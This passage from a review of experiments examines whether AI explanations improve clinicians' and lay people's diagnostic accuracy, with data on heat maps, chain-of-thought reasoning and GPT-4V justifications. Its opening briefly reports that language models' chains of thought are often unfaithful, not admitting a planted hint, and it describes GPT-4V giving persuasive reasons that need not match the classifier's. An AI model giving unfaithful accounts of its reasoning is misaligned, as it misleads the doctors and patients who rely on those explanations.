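These results may not fully apply to ordinary use, where nobody has planted a hint. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that chains of thought are often unfaithful in natural settings too, although that is a broader question than whether a model admits to using a hint. Faithfulness also varies with the model and the task, so a result from exam questions may not hold for a chatbot that summarises a patient's records. A doctor who doubts a particular reason can remove the detail it cites and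 ask again, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest for other models. Repeating this several times is preferable, because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try.

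## Experiments with clinicians

Most researchers have used vignette studies to test whether explanations help clinicians. In these studies, the researchers already know the right diagnosis, and wrong advice can't harm a patient.

### What a fair test needs

If doctors diagnose pneumonia more accurately with software that gives a prediction and a heat map than with no software, the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. To measure the heat map's effect, researchers need another group that sees the same prediction without it. With a language model, they also have to check that both groups receive the same advice, because prompting a model to explain its answer can change that answer.

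The software must also be wrong in some of the cases. Imagine an explanation that is persuasive but contains no useful information. Doctors follow the software's advice 80% of the time without the explanation and 90% of the time with it, whether the advice is right or wrong. There are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. Out of 100 cases:

| Cases in which the software is right | Correct diagnoses without the explanation | Correct diagnoses with it |
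|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 80 | 68 | 74 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 38 | 34 |

In an experiment with perfect software, this explanation would raise doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points. If the software were right in 80 of 100 cases, accuracy would rise by six points, but that overall gain would not show that doctors caught only two of the software's 20 errors, down from four. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

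Experiments should give some participants correct advice and others wrong advice on each case. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), an experiment on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs, used 18 correct recommendations and six wrong ones, but gave every participant the same advice for each image. The paper acknowledges that the six images with wrong advice may also have been harder to read, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a difficult image.

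If the same doctors work both with and without explanations, half of them should start with explanations and half without. Otherwise practice or tiredness could look like an effect of the explanations.

Clinicians' trust in an AI system is a poor substitute for their accuracy as a measure of whether explanations help. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 doctors and pharmacists. The participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong ones. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are not a much better measure. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 eye doctors often overestimated how well they understood what an AI system showed them.

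### Sound and biased advice on respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues came close to a fair test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for an online experiment with nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

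The clinicians judged two vignettes without AI, and their accuracy on these, 73%, served as the baseline. For six others they saw a model's predictions, and the researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heat maps. In three of the six, the predictions came from a sound model. In the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Accuracy changed from the baseline as follows, in percentage points:

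| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the prediction, although people sometimes cite all of it as the benefit of explanations. The heat maps added 1.5 points, and the margins of error for the gains with and without them overlap widely. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points clinicians had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

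This second result is harder for supporters of heat maps to dismiss, because one of the main reasons for showing a heat map is to help clinicians catch a model that relies on the wrong thing. These models relied on things like the patient's age, and the clinicians still followed much of their bad advice.

If the four figures are accurate, clinicians shown predictions alone would do worse than with no AI once the model gave biased advice for more than about 20% of patients, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. The differences behind this gap may be due to chance, so the heat maps may not have raised the limit at all. Because the researchers built in the bias, the experiment doesn't show how often a hospital would get advice this bad.

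Most of the participants were not imaging specialists, and a radiologist might have been quicker to notice a heat map in the wrong place. But Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not make them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions, even with numerical scores added. In that experiment the researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a faulty method of generating the maps does not explain the result.

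Written explanations may encourage overreliance more than other kinds do. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, text led participants to rely too much on the AI, and showing a heat map beside the text reduced this effect. Participants may have found it easier to doubt a fluent sentence when they could compare it with a marked area of the image.

### Explanations for dermatologists and neurosurgeons

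Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a different kind of explanation, in which the system named the visual features that dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole and outlined where it had found them. Each of 76 dermatologists judged 16 close-up images, half of them melanomas, first with only the system's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well.

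The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant, though it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same.

All the dermatologists first judged the images using AI without explanations, then judged the same images with explanations at least two weeks later. By the second round, they had practised the task and had already seen the system's diagnosis of every image. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before, citing research on radiologists, but this doesn't address the effect of practice. The researchers also accept that the dermatologists may have concentrated harder in one round than in the other. A comparison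 group that used AI without explanations in both rounds would have shown how much people improve without them.

Of the 76 dermatologists, 25 took part on site, where the researchers tracked their eyes with a dedicated device instead of a webcam. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant. The rise was about as large as in the whole group, so the lack of significance may be due to the smaller number of participants.

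In the eye-tracking data, the dermatologists disagreed with the AI in 109 of 753 recorded readings in the first round and in 95 in the second. The explanations may have raised their scores by leading them to agree with the AI more often, if the AI was right in most of these cases. Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds when the AI was wrong. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of a small improvement, but not that dermatologists became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

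An earlier experiment by the same group found a smaller gain that was not significant, although the dermatologists' trust and confidence rose. Its screen listed every feature the system detected, including doubtful ones. The 2025 version showed only the feature the system was most confident about, which may have been easier to use and was more likely to be right.

Neurosurgeons gained less from heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues had 35 of them read 25 brain scans each. The surgeons diagnosed 82.5% of cases correctly on their own, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct diagnosis for every five surgeons. When the heat map prompted a surgeon to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. The experiment used SmoothGrad, the method whose maps had differed most between two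 similar networks in the tests by Arun and colleagues.

The three stages came in a fixed order, so the surgeons had extra time with each scan before they saw the heat map. If the extra time had any effect, it should have improved the heat map's result, so the tiny gain is stronger evidence that the heat map helped little.

More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians received increasing amounts of explanation, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one, and found the detailed versions harder to understand. Their trust in the system did not change significantly.

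### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result in favour of explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

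The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of text from GPT-4, a large language model. One group saw a short answer with a single diagnosis and little or no reasoning. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The last group saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

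| | Short answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 80% |
| Gain over radiologists without AI | 5.0 points, not significant | 2.5 points, not significant | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

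The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the ranked list, the last two rows count only the top diagnosis.

Step-by-step reasoning outperformed the short answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct a language model's errors.

Their own figures give little support to that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with the short answer (25–31%). The two groups differed more when GPT-4 was right, because those who saw the reasoning were more willing to accept its diagnosis. This still helps patients, but it is a different benefit. The danger of the ranked list is clearer, since radiologists who saw it followed a wrong top diagnosis more than twice as often as the other groups.

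The advice the two groups received also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and in 15 when it gave the short answer, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have scored five percentage points higher with the step-by-step version. This difference may have been luck, because GPT-4 can give different answers to the same question.

To deal with this, Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which all three kinds of text had a correct diagnosis and explanation, or all had a wrong one. Their reported percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases qualified. Radiologists were right in 77.6% of these cases without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. The step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and the ranked list, which had the lowest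 accuracy of the three formats across all 20 cases, now had the highest.

This is a weak test, though, because it used only eight cases and scores near 95% left little room for improvement. GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of the cases, so the test can't show whether reasoning helps when the model is wrong. The researchers also point out that they had removed the cases where AI support made the largest difference.

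Their alternative analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer, a significant difference. A radiologist who would get 70% of cases right with the short answer would get about 79% right with step-by-step reasoning.

The adjusted analysis uses more of the data but, unlike the smaller comparison, assumes that right advice is equally helpful in every case and wrong advice equally harmful. The cases GPT-4 got wrong differed somewhat between formats, and some were harder than others. A radiologist who overrode a wrong answer was more likely to reach the right diagnosis if the case was easy, whatever text she had read.

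Other adjustments weaken the result. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the gain from step-by-step reasoning over the short answer was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). However, the paper prints the same figures twice in that passage, and one may be a mistake. After adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the researchers found a gain of only 2.5 points. But longer reading time may be part of how an explanation works, so removing its effect could hide a real benefit.

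Step-by-step reasoning probably did help these radiologists, but the 7.2-point gain includes an advantage in GPT-4's answers, and we can't tell from this experiment how large the gain would be without it. A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis for each case the same and vary only the text around it.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. By the joint-accuracy formula, even the radiologists who saw its reasoning overrode more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. This version of GPT-4 dates from February 2024, and newer language models may be right more often. If so, radiologists would have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake.

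### Treatment choices, and who benefits

Clinicians choosing a treatment may use explanations differently from those making a diagnosis, because they often have to decide on an amount. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients. An AI recommendation changed the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation did not change them further. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations had influenced them.

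That experiment measured influence, not whether the doses were right, so a doctor it recorded as uninfluenced may have rightly ignored a poor recommendation. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors paid no more attention to the explanation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A doctor can open a list of the ten facts that mattered most to the recommendation. The method calculates how much single facts and pairs of facts contributed, much as a Shapley attribution does. Three specialists repeatedly reviewed the explanations, and engineers then added constraints so that the lists agreed with medical knowledge.

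These constraints make an explanation more plausible, but they could make it less faithful by leaving out a fact the model relied on.

Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately when the system came with explanations, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups felt more confident.

The greater benefit for junior clinicians agrees with an X-ray experiment, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, that compared 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors with 106 radiologists. Marks on the image made the non-radiologists more accurate but had no significant effect on the radiologists, and neither group became more confident. The experiment's title refers to correct advice, so its result doesn't show how marks affect doctors when the advice is wrong.

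Experience does not always have this effect. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' experience and how much they benefited from explanations. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cite a study in which experts benefited from explanations of uncertain advice and non-experts did not. An expert may be able to judge whether the reasons are good, which protects the patient when the AI is wrong. A beginner may benefit mainly from being guided towards the right answer, which does not provide that protection.

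### The format of a chatbot's explanation

Developers also have to choose how to lay out an explanation. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners use a chatbot to diagnose lung conditions in 40 cases each, choosing from three possible diagnoses. The chatbot presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. It made few errors in some blocks of cases and more in others.

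| | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 4.05 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 3.53 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but trust did. Doctors trusted highlighted text more than a table by over a point, although the researchers had expected highlighted text to receive the lowest trust scores. Several doctors said they preferred the highlighted text because it was familiar from other chatbots.

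All four groups of cases came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. The cases may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Even with the less reliable chatbot, the doctors were right 95.5% of the time, which means they rejected most of its wrong answers. Each case took 18 seconds longer with the flowchart than with the table, which may matter more to a busy clinic than any of the accuracy figures.

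### Why the reviews look more favourable

Reviews of experiments with clinicians give a mixed picture, and the most favourable review covers medical imaging. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 34 of which explicitly measured the clinicians' decisions or accuracy. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, and 13 of these measured how explanations affected performance. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of trust.

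| | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging review: decisions or accuracy (34 studies) | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Review of larger studies: performance (13 studies) | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Review of trust (10 studies) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Explanations improved decisions in about two-thirds of the studies in the imaging review, but in fewer than two-fifths of those in the review of larger studies.

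Part of the reason is that the studies made different comparisons. The imaging review accepted studies that compared explained AI with either no AI or plain AI. It cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but the AI's prediction accounted for 5.2 of those six percentage points, and the heat map's contribution was not significant. Jackson and colleagues would not count a gain from the prediction as a benefit of the explanation.

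About two-thirds of the studies in the imaging review were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer. In a group that size, one or two unusually good readers can change the average by several points. Researchers and journals have less reason to publish a small study that found no effect, so the published small studies are likely to be the more encouraging ones.

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. However, a low-risk rating does not mean that a study measured diagnoses well. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians who said that they understood and trusted heat maps.

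Three of the eight studies gave clear results on how explanations affected diagnosis. Heat maps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, and the clinicians in the breast cancer study became less accurate when given more detail. In the third study, 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses when a system with heat maps ran in their department. The better studies are therefore less favourable to explanations than the total of 23 out of 34 suggests, although three studies are too few to establish that explanations don't work.

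The kind of explanation may also matter. Most of the imaging studies tested heat maps or other feature attributions. Ud Din and colleagues think similar cases, counterfactual images and named medical findings are more promising. In one experiment with 16 readers, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with explanations based on medical concepts, whereas heat maps and similar methods had not helped ten radiologists find prostate lesions.

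These are small studies. The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual images is a randomised experiment in which 118 people understood and trusted them more than two other kinds of explanation. But the participants were not medical experts, and the review emphasises results on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Similar cases and counterfactuals may be better than heat maps, but researchers have yet to show this in a large experiment on clinicians' accuracy.

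Only six of the imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's errors. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. Both positive studies used designs meant to make doctors think harder. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of marking the image.

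Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance more when it came with an explanation. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should. An average over all cases can hide either effect, and it also depends on how often the researchers had the AI give wrong advice. Explanations that raised accuracy in an experiment could therefore lower it in a hospital where the AI makes more mistakes.

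## Experiments and surveys with patients and the public

A patient who photographs a mole and asks an app about it may have nothing to check the app's explanation against, whereas a doctor can draw on her training. Many people already consult AI without a doctor. Digital Health Insights cites a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which one in three people said they had used AI chatbots for advice on physical or mental health.

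### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026. The main results that Digital Health Insights quotes from the journal version match those in the 2025 preprint, which gives more detail.

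The researchers recruited 623 adults without medical training and taught them the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two, close to its accuracy in testing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

- the AI's diagnosis with a confidence figure and nothing else
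- the diagnosis with a heat map made by Grad-CAM
- the diagnosis with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the diagnosis with written reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images

All four groups received diagnoses from the same model, so this was a cleaner comparison than the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format of its answer.

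A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain the reason for that diagnosis in a few short points. They told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and did not ask for signs against the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its reasons could be plausible but would match the classifier's actual reasons only by chance. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V gave reasons for melanoma, for example that one half of the mole did not match the other.

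Across all four displays, accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons did best overall because the AI was usually right. They beat the diagnosis alone by 2.9 points, about the same as the gain Chanda and colleagues found from explanations among dermatologists, but here the difference was not statistically significant.

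Each image had only two possible answers, so a person who got one right when the AI was wrong must have rejected its advice. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written reasons made people follow the AI 4.8 percentage points more often when it was right and 6.5 points more often when it was wrong. A persuasive explanation with no useful information would have much the same effect. Reasons that helped people judge the advice would have made them follow wrong advice less often.

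### The break-even point

Whether written reasons are worth adding therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of cases in which it is. Written reasons beat the bare diagnosis when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p > 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. The net effect on accuracy, compared with no AI, would be:

| AI is right in | Diagnosis only | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
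| 95% of cases | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% (the experiment) | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 40% | −5.3 | −7.3 |

At the break-even point, people would do better with no AI. A bare diagnosis does more good than harm only if the AI is right in more than about 63% of cases, and the threshold with written reasons is about 61%. On these figures, any AI accurate enough to help would raise lay people's average accuracy more with written reasons than without them. This result is more favourable than the headlines about misled patients suggest.

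The calculation assumes that each right answer adds a fixed amount and each wrong answer subtracts a fixed amount, however accurate the AI is overall. But people who kept seeing obvious mistakes might start to ignore the AI. A less accurate AI might also make its mistakes on different images, which people could find easier or harder to judge for themselves.

The 58% is also a rough estimate. Neither the extra gain when the AI was right (P = 0.183) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (P = 0.108) was statistically significant on its own, but the 11.3-point difference between the two effects was (P = 0.032). The experiment is therefore fair evidence that written reasons help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, but its results are too imprecise to establish where the gain and loss balance.

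Average accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, although missing a melanoma is by far the worse mistake for somebody deciding whether to see a doctor. Across all the displays, AI reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, but it raised accuracy on melanomas by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

### Poor explanations and confident mistakes

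Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written reasons still gained roughly nine points more than those shown similar cases and 11 points more than those shown heat maps. (The preprint's text and appendix give slightly different figures.) When the AI was wrong and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, people given written reasons lost about 12 points more than those shown heat maps.

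These comparisons suggest that lay people did not need good reasons to be persuaded, although the dermatologists agreed only moderately in their ratings. When the AI was wrong, confidence was also a poorer guide to whether people were right among those who had read written reasons.

Xu and colleagues suggest that prose is easier to take in than a heat map or a set of photographs, and that it changes what people see. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again and find irregularity in an ambiguous edge. The X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues gives this idea some support, since text also led the doctors and medical students in it to rely too much on AI.

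The prompt given to GPT-4V may have strengthened the effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it could have encouraged a confident tone, and they used GPT-4V's first output. An explanation that also listed the signs against melanoma might have been less persuasive when the diagnosis was wrong, but the study didn't test one. The experiment also used a model from early 2024.

The researchers also identified a group of "deferential" people, who never got an image right when the AI was wrong. Without AI, these people had been less accurate than everybody else, at 65.8% compared with 72.5%. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the most deferential users as the worst performers without help.

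Part of that result comes from how deference was defined. Each person saw only two images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both wrong 9% of the time, and someone who was right half the time would do so 25% of the time. Weak performers would therefore count as deferential more often even if nobody deferred to the AI.

### Doctors and medical students naming skin diseases

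The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without the patient's history or an examination, and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, the doctors put the right disease first 11.5% of the time.

With AI, the doctors' first choice was right in about 33% of cases, an increase of 21.5 points. The AI's suggestion was right in about 79% of cases, so doctors would have done far better by copying it. The right disease appeared somewhere in the doctors' lists about 60% of the time with AI, up from 16%. The doctors often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own first choice.

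The bare diagnosis helped the doctors most and written reasons helped them least, whereas among lay people it was the other way round:

| Display | Gain in first-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 25.8 points |
| Similar cases | 20.9 |
| Heat map | 19.3 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 |

The 8.1-point gap between the bare diagnosis and written reasons was not statistically significant (P = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the bare diagnosis to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons. The experiment averaged fewer than 40 doctors per display, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

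In the MIT article, Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" but does not mention, as Digital Health Insights does, that the difference could be due to chance. A hospital manager who read only the MIT article might conclude that explanations make doctors perform worse, which the study does not establish.

Both Zewe and Columbia DBMI also report that wrong advice did not mislead the doctors. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw, but it had little room to fall. They averaged 11.5% right without AI, so they could lose at most about 11.5 points, while the lay people could lose up to about 70. Because the scoring counted only correct diagnoses, a doctor might have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's in many cases without affecting the result.

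Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students to try to allow for the difference in tasks. The share who were deferential was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors. The same definition is a problem here too, because students who know less about skin disease will more often fail on the images where the AI is wrong, whether or not they defer to it. Columbia DBMI goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but comparing students with doctors can't show that a doctor with 20 years of practice resists bad advice better than one with five.

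A fairer test of resilience would use cases that doctors usually get right on their own. Jabbour and colleagues used such cases, and biased predictions made the clinicians much less accurate.

Written reasons did have one apparent benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). A doctor who recognizes when she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which could be useful even if her first guess is no better.

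The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's answer. In half of the conditions, people judged each image before seeing it, and in the other half they saw it straight away. Final accuracy was about the same in both. Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, in the condition with written reasons. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had about 19 doctors, so that increase represents three or four people. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents it as a vulnerability among doctors. Asking for the user's own opinion first takes little effort and may well be sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

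The classifier's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%, but the researchers picked images so that it would be right much more often in the experiment. The doctors' overall gain of 21.5 points is therefore weak evidence of what they would gain from using this classifier on their own patients.

### Lay readers of radiology reports

An older experiment had a more positive result with a cruder kind of explanation. For *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), Genc, Ahsen and Zhang recruited 4,302 American online workers in spring 2019. Each read one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear), and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. Patients face a similar problem when they read their own test results online.

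Some of the workers saw no AI prediction, some saw only the prediction, and some also saw the words that had contributed most to it. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, those words were "normal" and "clear". The researchers used two versions of the AI, one correct on 89% of the sentences and the other on 70%.

Three workers judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers counted the majority answer. Overall, the odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high with the word list as with the prediction alone. The benefit was clearest for sentences that the workers without AI had got wrong:

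| | Prediction only | Prediction and word list |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76.4% correct | 88.9% correct |
| AI wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row shows that an explanation made people less likely to accept wrong advice, the opposite of what happened with moles. The reason Genc and colleagues offer is that when the AI was wrong, the list of supposed signs of disease often contained words such as "left" or "canal", and a reader with no medical training can tell that "left" is not a symptom.

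The word list came from the model's own ranking of words, so a bad prediction could produce a visibly bad explanation. GPT-4V had instructions to justify whatever diagnosis it received, and it could nearly always produce a justification. The two experiments differ in many other ways, and no one has compared these explanations on the same task. But together they suggest that lay people can catch a mistake when the explanation is faithful enough to expose it and simple enough for them to notice it. Most lay people would find it harder to tell whether a heat map on a mole was highlighting the wrong thing.

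The result should be read with caution because the table covers only sentences that the workers without AI had misjudged. An explanation does most harm when it leads people to misjudge something they would otherwise have got right. Genc and colleagues give no separate figures for sentences that the workers without AI had judged correctly but the AI got wrong. Across all the sentences that the workers without AI had judged correctly, the word list had no significant effect.

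Using the majority answer of three workers can also obscure what individuals did. If each of three people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Because each worker judged only one sentence, nobody in the experiment changed their mind. The researchers inferred people's first impressions from other workers' answers.

The paper's abstract also contradicts its regression results. The abstract says that explanations help more when the AI is confident, but the regressions show a significant benefit only when the AI's confidence was low. The regression result makes more practical sense, since people have more use for extra information when a prediction is uncertain, but the paper needs a correction before anyone designs software based on either claim.

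### Accuracy or explanation: what the public chooses

People may want explanations whether or not these make them more accurate. They may want to understand what is happening to them, for instance, or to take part in the decision, which is a premise of the argument from informed consent. Surveys can measure how much people want explanations, but the answers depend heavily on what they would have to give up to get them.

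*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in England that weighed accuracy against explainability. Each jury had 18 members of the public and spent five days on the question. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy in the two medical scenarios, diagnosing a stroke and matching kidneys to transplant patients. In the other two scenarios, recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more.

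The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. They favoured accuracy where they thought a mistake would seriously harm the person concerned, and explanations where people could learn from them and improve their prospects, or where someone might use them to find bias. A rejected job applicant can act on the reason for her rejection, whereas a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly.

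These juries took place before chatbots became common, and 36 people are too few to represent a country. But the jurors had more time to think than people answering a poll, and they faced the choice that London and Rudin argue about. Their verdict on medical AI is close to London's position and consistent with Rudin's rule, which allows a black box when it is more accurate.

A Danish survey from the same year, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues ran a choice experiment, in which 1,027 adults repeatedly chose between imaginary AI systems for hospitals, and used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. The most important feature was that a doctor should have final responsibility, with 46.8% of the total weight. Explainability came second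 with 27.3%, and testing for discrimination third with 14.8%. Everything else, including accuracy, made up about 11%.

The weights do not mean that Danes would accept a much less accurate system in return for an explanation. In this kind of survey, a feature's weight depends on the range of options offered. If every system on offer is fairly accurate, accuracy will matter little to the choice. Respondents could also ask for both an explanation and a responsible doctor, and many may have assumed that the doctor would catch the AI's mistakes. The English jurors had to choose between systems in which better explanations meant lower accuracy.

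Both results are consistent with the public wanting explanations but being willing to give them up for a more reliable diagnosis. Neither shows what the explanation should look like. A Danish respondent who chose "explainable" AI might have imagined a conversation with a doctor, while a developer might provide a heat map.

### Satisfaction and better decisions

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report on the website Bioengineer, describes a more recent experiment on the kind of explanation people prefer. Doctors and "patient proxies", people standing in for patients, assessed different explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

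A man might learn from a counterfactual that the app would have classified his mole as harmless if its border had been smoother. He would probably like this explanation because it is short and refers to something he can see. The result also fits the randomised experiment in the imaging review, in which lay people favoured counterfactual images. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the man will make a better decision. He might be just as pleased with a clear counterfactual when the app is wrong, and so put off seeing a doctor.

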